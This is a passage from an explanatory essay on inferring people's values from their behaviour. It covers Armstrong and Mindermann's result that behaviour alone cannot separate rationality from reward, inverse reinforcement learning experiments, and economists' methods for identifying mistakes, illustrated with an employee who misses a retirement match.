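Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this does not work. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because a program that has the pair needs only one more short step, applying the planner to the reward function, to get the behaviour. But a program that has the behaviour can also construct an absurd pair in a few more lines. For the employee, whose behaviour is to stay out on every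 payday, three absurd pairs are:

- a planner that stays out whatever she wants, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for staying out and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for staying out and 0 for anything else.

Each of these pairs has a description barely longer than that of the behaviour itself, so all of them are among the simplest compatible pairs. The zero reward, which fitted any behaviour under the perfect-optimiser model, appears again among them.

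Besides the absurd pairs, there is another pair that fits the employee's behaviour equally well. It reverses both halves of the correct pair, so that she wants the opposite of what she really wants and pursues it in the opposite way. The two reversals cancel out and her behaviour is unchanged. The program needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity can hardly distinguish what she wants from its exact reverse.

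Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that a sensible pair, one that matches people's judgements about what is rational, is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. One of their informal arguments is that a sensible pair has to contain a lot of detail about biases. In a well-known experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for various goods. A sensible planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs contain no such detail, since they treat every action as perfectly right or perfectly wrong.

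Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Their judgements vary between cultures and individuals, and a good argument for the other side can change even one person's judgement. Choosing a sensible pair therefore requires deciding whose judgement to use, and the behaviour does not contain that information. Mindermann and Armstrong add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

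### How much depends on the language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct account of the employee and every other pair takes millions of characters. The correct account would then be the simplest, but only because the designer chose the language to make it so.

Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations be short to write, such as adding a minus sign, finding the largest number in a list, or applying a planner to a reward function. They call a language reasonable if these operations never add more than some constant c to the length of a planner-reward pair. Their results then hold to within c. They give no figure for c, saying only that it should be intuitively low.

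The missing figure matters because, in the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior. If reversing both halves of a pair takes ten extra bits, the reversed pair starts out 1,024 times less likely than the original. An analyst might reasonably consider that good enough, especially since both pairs predict the same behaviour and no later observation could change the odds. The same reviewer complained that the constant in the submitted draft had no upper bound, and that a large constant would make the results much less impressive.

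But the analyst could not rely on the ten bits, because they depend on the programming language. In a language whose basic search command finds the smallest number instead of the largest, the perverse planner is shorter to write, so the odds favour the reversed pair. The analyst could not tell from the employee's behaviour which language to use.

The conjecture is more open to doubt than the theorems. Human behaviour is complex, so the shortest program that generates it is complex too, and the conjecture requires the sensible pair to be more complex still. If people do act by combining goals with imperfect reasoning, that program might contain both, and the sensible pair would then be close to the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong's point about disagreement partly answers this, since a program could generate everything a person does without identifying which actions are mistakes. The reviewer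 found their explanation convincing and raised the paper's score, but they did not prove the conjecture.

### Other ways to rule out the absurd pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even if an analyst counts running time as well as length, to account for short programs that take a very long time to run. The inert planner with a reward of zero runs as fast as the behaviour itself, because it never uses the reward. The other absurd pairs run almost as fast if the planner has access to the reward function's program and can use it to skip some of the computation.

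Limiting only the planner's complexity does not help either, because two of the absurd pairs have very simple planners. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the inert planner paired with a reward of zero. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three absurd pairs, but it still allows a mixture that treats the employee as inert on odd paydays and as a perfect optimiser on even ones. An analyst who bans each absurd pair as it comes up will keep finding slightly altered versions.

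One reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an online essay that presents the same argument, proposed the more natural solution of assuming only that agents learn. Someone offered a cupcake and a cricket might eat the cricket the first time and cry. If by the fiftieth time she reliably chooses the cupcake and smiles, the observer can infer that she prefers cupcakes. But this inference assumes that her planner improves with experience instead of getting worse. The same record would also fit someone who loves crickets and whose perverse planner gets better with practice at avoiding them.

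Another reader thought that the framework might not apply to people. A retractable pen writes until someone presses its button, but nobody asks what the pen wants. The reader also compared reward functions to Earth-centred models of astronomy, which could fit any orbit with enough adjustments. On this view, some reward functions are more convenient than others, but none is the true one. That would undermine both the question about the employee and its answer, yet most people think it is simply true that she would like another $507.

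*Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* argues that this problem matters in practice, although sceptical arguments usually do not. It therefore rejects the reply that we can ignore the problem as we ignore the suggestion that a demon is faking everything we see. Favouring simpler explanations does not solve the problem, and anyone who builds an AI system to serve people's preferences has to get those preferences right.

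People judge what others want and how they go wrong all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about both that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and propose finding the smallest set that would let an analyst infer the rest from data.

Information from inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann return to the poker player who might be calling either to win money or to lose it to an opponent she wants to flatter. They write a short program for each version of her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, while the other estimates it from her opponent's confidence and calls if it is low. Anyone who read the programs could tell them apart, even when both led to the same call. But the reader would rely on the programmer's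 labels, such as "chance of winning", which a brain does not have.

### The model of mistakes does the work

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion without the theorems. He imagines an analyst with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The analyst must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it far from solved.

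Predictive accuracy, the usual standard for judging a model, is no use here. A perfectly accurate model of the employee predicts that she will leave her employer's matching contribution unclaimed, and a financial assistant that copied her predicted behaviour would leave it unclaimed too. To do better than she does, the assistant has to treat some of her behaviour as a mistake. The model of her mistakes determines which parts, which is why Christiano calls it "the main affair".

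He accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving, where people are nearly rational and the remaining errors are close to random. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks that a full account of how people fall short of their goals would be about as hard to write as a full account of their behaviour, and that progress in cognitive science might show that the question is badly defined.

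His argument does not prove that the problem has no solution. It shows that better prediction does not amount to progress on it.

### Slightly wrong models

In practice an analyst has to choose some model of the agent's limits, and the model will be at least slightly wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe how such errors can produce confident but false conclusions about values. The analyst may be wrong about what the agent can do, what it knows, or what it is planning. For example, a program that watches someone repeatedly forget her passwords might infer that she enjoys resetting them.

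One simulation illustrates the danger of reading mistakes as preferences. Alice, a procrastinator, has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work has a utility of −1 for her, and a program has to estimate the reward she gets from finishing. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. One version of the program models Alice as optimising apart from random errors. After she has put the task off for six days, it assigns a very high probability to the reward being worth less to her than the effort.

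Alice then finishes the task on the last day. The program's estimate jumps back to roughly where it started, because the program can only account for the whole sequence by treating Alice's behaviour as very erratic, which makes her choices weak evidence of what she wants. A second version, which allows for the possibility of hyperbolic discounting, never assigns a high probability to her not caring. If the observations had ended on the sixth day, the data would have contained no sign that the first version was wrong.

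A correct account of someone's goals can even predict their behaviour less accurately than a false one. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that models the person as enjoying boring work is right 99 per cent of the time. A program that models the goal correctly could be right every time, but a small error elsewhere in its model could reduce its accuracy to below 99 per cent.

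Suppose the employee really is a naive procrastinator, and the form takes $46 of effort, just above the $45.50 at which she starts putting it off. An analyst who has the right model but estimates the effort at $45 will predict that she signs up on the first payday and collects the match every time. That prediction will be wrong on all 26 paydays, while an analyst who wrongly thinks she dislikes money will be right on all of them.

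An analyst could correct the $45 figure once the prediction failed, but more data would not settle the case of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in a wide range of real and hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans argue that it may still be false, because he may be in denial about the risks or convinced that he would relapse. People judge such cases from what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans doubt that this knowledge can easily be reduced to a formal rule for choosing between models.

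### Which errors matter

Some mistakes in the choice model do little harm. For example, if an agent's errors are random, an analyst can misjudge the rationality parameter and still learn what the agent prefers.

Mistakes about present bias are more serious, especially for an agent who is nearly time-consistent. If the employee is naive and puts off the form, the least effort that could explain the delay depends on the weight the analyst assumes:

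| Assumed present-bias weight | Least effort that explains the delay |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | $45.50 |
| 0.9 | $175.50 |
| 0.95 | $370.50 |
| 1 (time-consistent) | $507 |

Changing the weight from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles the inferred dislike of the form. Few experiments could measure one person's present bias that precisely. Skalse and Abate proved that, for agents of this kind, even knowing the exact weight would not always be enough to identify the reward function.

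If the analyst knows the agent's bias, the bias can make the agent's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent moves away from a dangerous hole whatever it wants, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its preferences. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can infer which reward that is, but only if they know the agent is optimistic.

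### Learning the planner from data

An analyst could try to learn the planner and the reward function together instead of assuming a particular bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this on simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents were optimal. Others were naive or sophisticated about their own time inconsistency, could see only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The researchers also made a version of each type that chose with random errors.

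A neural network served as the planner, taking a grid and a reward function as input and producing behaviour as output. Researchers can train such a network to imitate an agent whose rewards they know, then search for the rewards that would make the network behave like another agent with unknown rewards.

The theorems show that this cannot work without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues added some. Both of their methods assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. One also assumed that the researchers knew what the agent wanted on 7,000 of the 8,000 grids. The other assumed no known rewards but required the agent to be close to optimal. Shah explains in an interview with Daniel Filan that the code implemented this last requirement only through the order of training. The researchers first trained the network to imitate optimal agents, then let it adjust to the biased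 ones and assumed it would stay close to its starting point.

To measure success, they calculated how much reward someone would collect by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function, as a share of the most that was available:

| How the program treated the agent | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed it was optimal | 67 per cent |
| Assumed it was optimal apart from random errors | 80 per cent |
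| Learned the planner from grids with known rewards | 90 per cent |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86 per cent |
| Learned planner and rewards together, without that start | 3 per cent |

Learning the planner therefore did better on average than assuming a wrong one, provided the researchers supplied an extra assumption. Without it, the method learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted, yet it predicted their behaviour best. It correctly predicted 72 per cent of an optimal agent's moves when the researchers rearranged the walls, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal.

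The network was also an imperfect planner. When the researchers replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed optimality, the score for optimal agents rose from 87 per cent with the first learning method to 98 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

Their detailed results are less one-sided. The exact calculation also scored at least 96 per cent for naive, sophisticated, overconfident and underconfident agents, although its assumption was wrong for all of them. Shah and colleagues suggest, of a similar pattern, that assuming optimality works when the agent eventually reaches the best square, because the program then needs little other information. But for an otherwise optimal agent that made random errors, the exact calculation scored only 9 per cent. Its average over all the agents was 72 per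 cent, well below either of the learning methods that worked. The harm from a wrong model depends on the kind of mistake and on the task, and these tasks were small simulations with no human subjects.

To use the more successful method on the employee, an analyst would need a set of choices for which he already knew what she wanted. Filan mentions that paying people in lottery tickets is one way to create such choices. Anyone who wants the prize and maximises expected utility values two tickets exactly twice as much as one, whatever money is worth to her. The analyst would still have to assume that the employee chooses this way. He would also have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes with lottery tickets as with retirement forms, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

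## Finding evidence that separates the explanations

An analyst who cannot tell from the employee's record what she wants can still change her situation and see what she does. The explanations for the missed $507 all fit the past 26 paydays, but they predict different responses if, for example, her employer gives her only until this evening to sign up. To interpret any such test, the analyst has to assume something about what she wants, and that assumption should be weak enough that few people would dispute it.

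### Using bets to find mistakes

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, propose a three-step procedure. First, the analyst makes a minimal assumption about a person's preferences, usually that she prefers more money to less, and uses bets to find out what she believes. Second, the analyst compares those beliefs with the facts. If they differ, either the assumption is wrong or she has made a mistake. Third, the analyst looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains her behaviour elsewhere, and uses it to work out what she wants where that is less obvious.

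A simple bet shows only which of two events she thinks more likely. To find her exact probability for an event, the researcher asks her to name a number q between 0 and 1, then draws a random number r from the same range. If r is below q, she can win $1 only if the event happens, and her chance of winning is then 1 − r. If r is q or more, she can win $1 only if the event does not happen, and her chance of winning is then r.

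Suppose she thinks the event has probability p. A bet on the event gives her a p × (1 − r) chance of winning, and a bet against it gives her a (1 − p) × r chance. The bet on the event is better whenever r is below p, so she does best by naming p. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because the prize is always $1.

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, work through an example with a fair coin. Someone chooses between gambles on the next flip, sometimes after seeing earlier flips:

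| Flips she has seen | Gamble she chooses | Gamble she turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | $85 if heads, $120 if tails | $120 if heads, $90 if tails |
| Three tails | $120 if heads, $85 if tails | $90 if heads, $120 if tails |
| None | $120 if heads, $90 if tails | $85 if heads, $120 if tails |
| None | $90 if heads, $120 if tails | $120 if heads, $85 if tails |

After three heads, she chooses an even chance of $85 or $120 over an even chance of $90 or $120. If she prefers more money and knows the coin is fair, no attitude to risk can explain this choice, so she must think tails is more likely than heads. If she cares only about the average payout, she must put the chance of tails above 54 per cent. Her choices after three tails show the opposite belief, and when she has seen no flips, she takes the better gamble. This pattern fits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due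 after a run of heads and heads after a run of tails.

The same person then gambles for fruit. After three heads, she chooses a gamble that gives four apples if heads and four oranges if tails over one that gives five oranges if heads and five apples if tails. After three tails, she chooses four oranges if heads and four apples if tails over five apples if heads and five oranges if tails. When she has seen no flips, she always prefers the gambles with five pieces of fruit.

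An analyst who assumed that she had correct beliefs might conclude that she usually wants more fruit but wants less of it after a streak. An analyst who knows about the gambler's fallacy can see that she gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges in the outcome she thinks more likely, so she likes oranges more than apples. If she puts the chance of tails at 70 per cent after three heads, and values each extra apple or orange as much as the last one of its kind, an orange must be worth at least 1.8 apples to her.

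She never directly chooses an orange over an apple, and her gambles do not get her more oranges. On average they give her two apples and two oranges, when she could have had two and a half of each. Her choices reveal a preference that they do not satisfy, and the analyst can see it only by identifying her mistake.

### Bets on one's own behaviour

People can also be wrong about what they will do. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, suggest a test in which someone who will later choose between candy and an apple first attaches a penny to one of them. If she attaches it to the apple and then eats the candy, she probably mispredicted her own choice.

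A researcher could test the employee for postponement by letting her choose between ten cents if she signs up on the next payday and ten cents if she doesn't. If she is naive about her present bias, she will bet on signing up and lose, possibly payday after payday. If she stays out because she hates the form, she will bet on staying out and win.

The stake must be too small to change what she does. In the earlier example, waiting felt only 15 cents better than signing up, so a 10-cent bet would not change her behaviour, but a $1 bet would make her sign up.

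The method also works poorly when behaviour is hard to predict. Someone who watches television on 75 per cent of evenings might still bet that she will exercise tonight, because the bet gives her a reason to do it. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that they have found no way to elicit beliefs in such cases.

Even a clear mistake can have more than one cause. In another of their examples, a pregnant woman predicts that she will give birth without an anaesthetic, then asks for one during labour. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she wanted to hold out and lacked the self-control. The bet alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the analyst has to find other situations in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

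### Why choices alone never settle welfare

Kőszegi and Rabin argue that nobody can draw conclusions about welfare without an assumption that cannot be checked against choices, even if everyone is perfectly rational and the analyst has unlimited data. This is their reply to economists who may object to any such assumption.

Their argument starts from the possibility that people care about which options they had as well as which one they got. An analyst can take any utility function that fits everything a person chooses and add 1,000 to the utility of every option on one menu. The ranking of options within each menu stays the same, so the new function fits her choices equally well. But according to it, she is happiest when she faces that menu. The analyst could have picked any menu, so the person's choices cannot show which menu is best for her.

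Asking her to choose between menus does not help, because she may care about everything she could have ended up with, however many steps the choice takes. In the authors' most extreme example, a person always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were her only option. Offering her a choice between "death only" and "death or cake" still lets her get the cake.

Nobody believes this about death, but other cases are more realistic. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. They may be glad that the stranger did well. Or they may hate hurting someone even more than they hate coming out behind, in which case they would have been happier if the experimenter had given them both $10 without offering a choice.

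Economists normally avoid the problem by assuming that an outcome is worth the same to a person whatever the alternatives were. This is often reasonable, but they cannot confirm it by observing choices. The same is true of an analyst's assumption that people prefer more money and an economist's assumption that they optimise.

Kőszegi and Rabin also criticise economists who respond to each newly discovered mistake by building a rational model that reproduces it. Such a model always exists. The gambler, for instance, might enjoy betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails. But nobody would have predicted that taste, and an economist who accepts it can no longer infer that the gambler likes oranges. The rational model also does not settle whether she is worse off after a streak, because the economist can add further tastes that give either answer.

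They argue that economists should prefer a rational explanation of odd behaviour when it is psychologically more plausible and predicts more. An employee who turned down the match and also refused overtime, gifts and refunds might really have little interest in money.

### What each explanation predicts

Bets are rather artificial, and the employer can run simpler tests. The table shows whether the employee would start collecting the money if her employer made only one change. It assumes that she has one more year to work, that a hidden cost would be worth $600 to her, and that she learns about the gain only if her employer explains it. In the deadline test, she has until this evening to sign up for the year. In the cash test, she can pick up an envelope containing $19.50 each payday.

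| Why she misses the match | Employer doubles the match | Employer explains the gain | Employer fills in the form | Employer sets a deadline | Employer enrols her unless she opts out | Employer offers cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is indifferent to money | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Filling in the form costs her $600 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Being in the plan costs her $600 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
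| She makes random errors | Almost always | Usually | Usually | Almost always | Usually | Usually |
| She has not heard of the match* | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| She keeps putting off the form | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She has not worked out the gain* | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

\* None of the six changes separates these two explanations.

The offer of cash is the best test of whether she cares about money, because only an employee who does not care would leave the envelope. The deadline separates postponement from dislike of the form. It gets a procrastinator to sign up at once, but an employee who would give up $600 to avoid the form still won't fill it in for $507. Doubling the match would persuade her in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish postponement from dislike.

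Unlike the other explanations, random error predicts that she would collect the money on most paydays even without a change, so her 26 misses already count heavily against it.

Automatic enrolment may be the most effective way to get her the money, but we would learn little from it about why she was missing it. Almost every explanation except a strong dislike of being in the plan predicts that she will stay in. An employee who does not understand the match might also opt out if she notices that her pay has fallen by $39.

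The employer could separate the two explanations marked with an asterisk by explaining the gain in stages. If an employee signs up on hearing that the match exists, she had not known about it, and if she signs up only after seeing the calculation, she had not worked it out. A researcher could also use bets to measure what she believes. If she puts a 95 per cent probability on each of the plan's rules but only 20 per cent on the claim that she could pay in $39, take it out again and end up $19.50 ahead, she knows the rules but has not worked out what they imply together. Being asked might start her thinking, so the researcher would have to record her answer before she could look anything up.

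Other pairs are harder to separate. An employee who wants money but never departs from the status quo would behave exactly like one who is indifferent to money. Both would stay out of the plan, stay in if enrolled, and leave the envelope on the desk. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems imply that any set of tests will leave some pair like this unseparated. An employee who is convinced that the plan will keep her $39, and does not believe her employer's explanation, would behave like someone who very strongly dislikes being in the plan. The six changes would not distinguish them, but a bet on whether she could get her money back might.

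### What such tests have found

The evidence from workplaces is suggestive, although few studies change only one thing at a time.

Larger stakes do not reliably lead people to take the arbitrage. Among the companies that Choi and colleagues studied, the one with the most generous employer match also had the largest average loss. That fits ignorance or a failure to work out the gain better than it fits a modest hidden cost. But the companies differed in other ways, so raising the match at a single company would be a better test.

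Explaining the gain also had little effect in their survey. Postponement predicts this result, because an employee who was putting off the form would not have needed the explanation, but a strong dislike of the plan predicts it too.

Handel's study of insurance choices comes closest to testing defaults and deadlines, because existing employees could keep their health plan by doing nothing, while new employees had no plan to keep. The difference between the two groups' choices suggests that the default kept existing employees in their plans. It does not show whether they were putting off the decision or had not noticed that prices had changed.

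Default contribution rates raise the same difficulty. The opt-out costs in Bernheim and colleagues' conventional model are implausibly large. This is evidence against the hidden-cost explanation, but it does not help the analyst choose between the others.

In Handel and Kolstad's survey, employees who had not used the high-deductible plan expected more paperwork than those who had, so they may have avoided the plan partly because they overestimated the paperwork. If a pre-filled form persuaded such an employee to join, it might have worked by showing her how short the form was rather than by saving her effort.

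For plain cash, the analyst has only the indirect evidence that the employee works for wages.

Most of these studies compare groups, because no one can run every test on the same person. For example, an employer cannot make an employee forget about the match once she knows about it. Suppose the employer randomly divides staff who miss the match into groups. In one group, 30 per cent join when given a deadline, and in another, 50 per cent join when given a pre-filled form. According to the table, people who are putting off the form respond to both, while people who hate the form respond only to the pre-filled one. If nobody else responds to either, 30 per cent are procrastinators and 20 per cent hate forms.

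That calculation depends on the employer having listed every reason. Some employees might ignore an urgent notice because they suspect fraud, and the employer would then undercount the procrastinators. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes the broader point that, without strong assumptions, data on choices usually only narrow down the range of preferences people might have. This casts doubt on behavioural economists' frequent claim that a planner can find the best policy for a population in which both preferences and mistakes vary.

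### The assumption that people value money

A sceptic might say that Kőszegi and Rabin's procedure is circular, because the analyst wants to find out whether the employee values money but starts by assuming that she does.

The analyst assumes that she values money in order to find out what she believes and why she misses the match. Those results could have turned out differently. She might, for example, have known every rule and correctly predicted that she would never sign up. The complaint would be fair if the analyst then presented the assumption itself as a finding.

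The analyst can also use the same data to test the assumption that she wanted the prize. Someone who did not care about money would have no reason to choose the better gamble when she had seen no flips, or to switch sides according to the last three flips. If her bets followed no pattern, the analyst should doubt that she wanted the prize. The envelope of cash provides another check. None of this is proof, because an indifferent person might behave in any way, but she would be unlikely to bet exactly like someone who wanted to win.

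The assumption sometimes fails in a way that matters. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of an investor who already owns shares. A dollar is worth more to her after a crash, when she is poorer, so she might bet on a crash without thinking it likely. The employee's bets about her retirement plan are less vulnerable to this problem because the sums are small compared with her pay.

### Keeping to choices

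The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a stricter approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argue that economics should confine itself to choices, and that findings from psychology and neuroscience cannot refute its models because those models make no claims about the mind. A critical response on the economics website Econlib (2006) accepts part of this argument, agreeing that fields that study entirely different things cannot contradict each other, just as a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers.

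Most of the tests in the table would satisfy this requirement, because they record only what the employee chooses when her employer changes something. The disagreement is about how to interpret the results. An economist who relies only on choices can report that the employee joins when there is a deadline and stays out otherwise, but cannot call either choice a mistake.

*How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economists already rely on evidence other than choices, because their theories contain claims that no general choice procedure could reveal. Kőszegi and Rabin make a similar argument about menus.

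Kőszegi and Rabin add that measures of happiness can sometimes answer the practical question without establishing why people act as they do. They cite a study by Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan, who used statistical methods to identify people likely to smoke and found that they were happier in places with higher tobacco taxes. If smokers were simply buying something they valued, a higher price should have made them worse off. Similarly, an employer could compare the well-being of staff who had to join the plan with that of staff who could choose, without knowing why so many stay out. Kőszegi and Rabin share the common doubts about how well anyone can measure happiness, but they think such measures can supplement the assumptions economists already make.

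Brain scans cannot simply replace other evidence of what an agent values. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) warns that high activity in the striatum, a region involved in processing rewards, does not directly measure welfare, because the signal depends on the context.

### Discarding only suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel stay closer to choices than Kőszegi and Rabin but still allow for some mistakes. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes each choice by the options available and by "ancillary conditions", features such as the default or the time of the decision that may affect behaviour but should not matter to a planner. They count one option as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Bernheim explains elsewhere that this defines welfare directly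 by choice, instead of treating choice as evidence of something else.

Suppose the employee stays out of the plan when that is the default, and stays in when her employer enrols her. She has chosen each option while the other was available, so we cannot use the rule to tell which is better for her.

Bernheim and Rangel would let the analyst discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding her options. In their example, someone chooses one thing when a researcher describes the options aloud and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide to what the person wants. A simple test of knowledge can also justify discarding a choice. If a quiz showed that the employee had never heard of the match while she was out of the plan, but understood it once she was in, the analyst would keep only her decision to stay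 in. Joining would then be better for her under the rule.

On this account, a choice is a mistake if it rests on a misunderstanding and contradicts the choices the person makes when better informed. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left. They avoid traffic when they see it coming, so we don't infer that they want to be run over.

Naive postponement may also be a reason to distrust a choice, since Bernheim and Rangel count wrong forecasts of the consequences among such reasons. The employee thinks she is delaying by one payday, but she is giving up the year's match. If someone instead knows exactly what she is doing, and prefers one option in advance and the other when the moment comes, Bernheim and Rangel see no way for choices to settle which is right. Asking her to choose which of her two choices should count does not help,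 because she would have to do that in advance too.

Discarding mistaken choices can also discard evidence about what an agent values. In the fruit example, an analyst who discarded every choice that the gambler's fallacy had affected would be left with the choices the agent made before seeing any flips. Those show only that she prefers five pieces of fruit to four, because the evidence that she likes oranges is in the discarded choices. Bernheim and Rangel accept that an analyst could in principle reinterpret a mistaken choice by working out what the person thought her options were, but they suspect that in most cases this is beyond what economics, psychology and neuroscience can currently do.

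The rule can also give the wrong answer if the analyst does not know which choices to distrust, as it did for the shopper who never noticed the muesli. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) repeats this criticism and adds that the rule often leaves options unranked because it requires so much consistency. The paper instead models attention explicitly and uses changes in the products' attributes to infer what people prefer.

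### The inner rational agent

A more fundamental objection is that people may have no hidden preferences for an analyst to recover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that much of behavioural economics models a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists then try to remove the effects of the shell and satisfy the inner agent's preferences. The paper criticises the work of Kőszegi and Rabin, and that of Bernheim and Rangel, on these grounds.

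In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it valued it at $7.12. The difference looks irrational because both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but it does not show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Correcting every error of reasoning might not reveal what someone really prefers either. They imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit a cafeteria displays more prominently, and then a version of him with the same feelings but unlimited intelligence, information and self-control. This Joe knows that the fruit is healthier and the cake more enjoyable, but his reasons may not settle which matters more. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front of the counter, and economists still can't tell which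 he really prefers.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for corrected preferences by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An analyst can look for the coherent set of preferences that best fits a person's attitudes without assuming that a flawless reasoner is hidden inside her. But more than one set might fit best. Joe's attitudes, for example, might be equally compatible with preferring cake and with preferring fruit.

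Infante and colleagues also criticised the work of the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who published a reply. In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they had attacked. Thoma (2020) calls their critique powerful and asks how economists can then measure the welfare of inconsistent people without imposing their own values.

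The objection is weaker against the claim that the employee is making a mistake. Infante and colleagues allow that some cases are fairly uncontroversial, such as households that pay more than they need to for identical gas or electricity. An analyst can rank those households' options by price, without guessing at anyone's hidden judgements. Similarly, the employee can have the same cash in hand with or without an extra $19.50 in her account, and an analyst who has ruled out a hidden drawback can rank those outcomes by the amount of money.

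She may, however, have no settled view about how much she ought to save. She might leave the money in the account whether her employer enrolled her at 3 per cent of pay or at 6 per cent. If she has no settled view about which rate is better, none of the tests in the table would reveal one.
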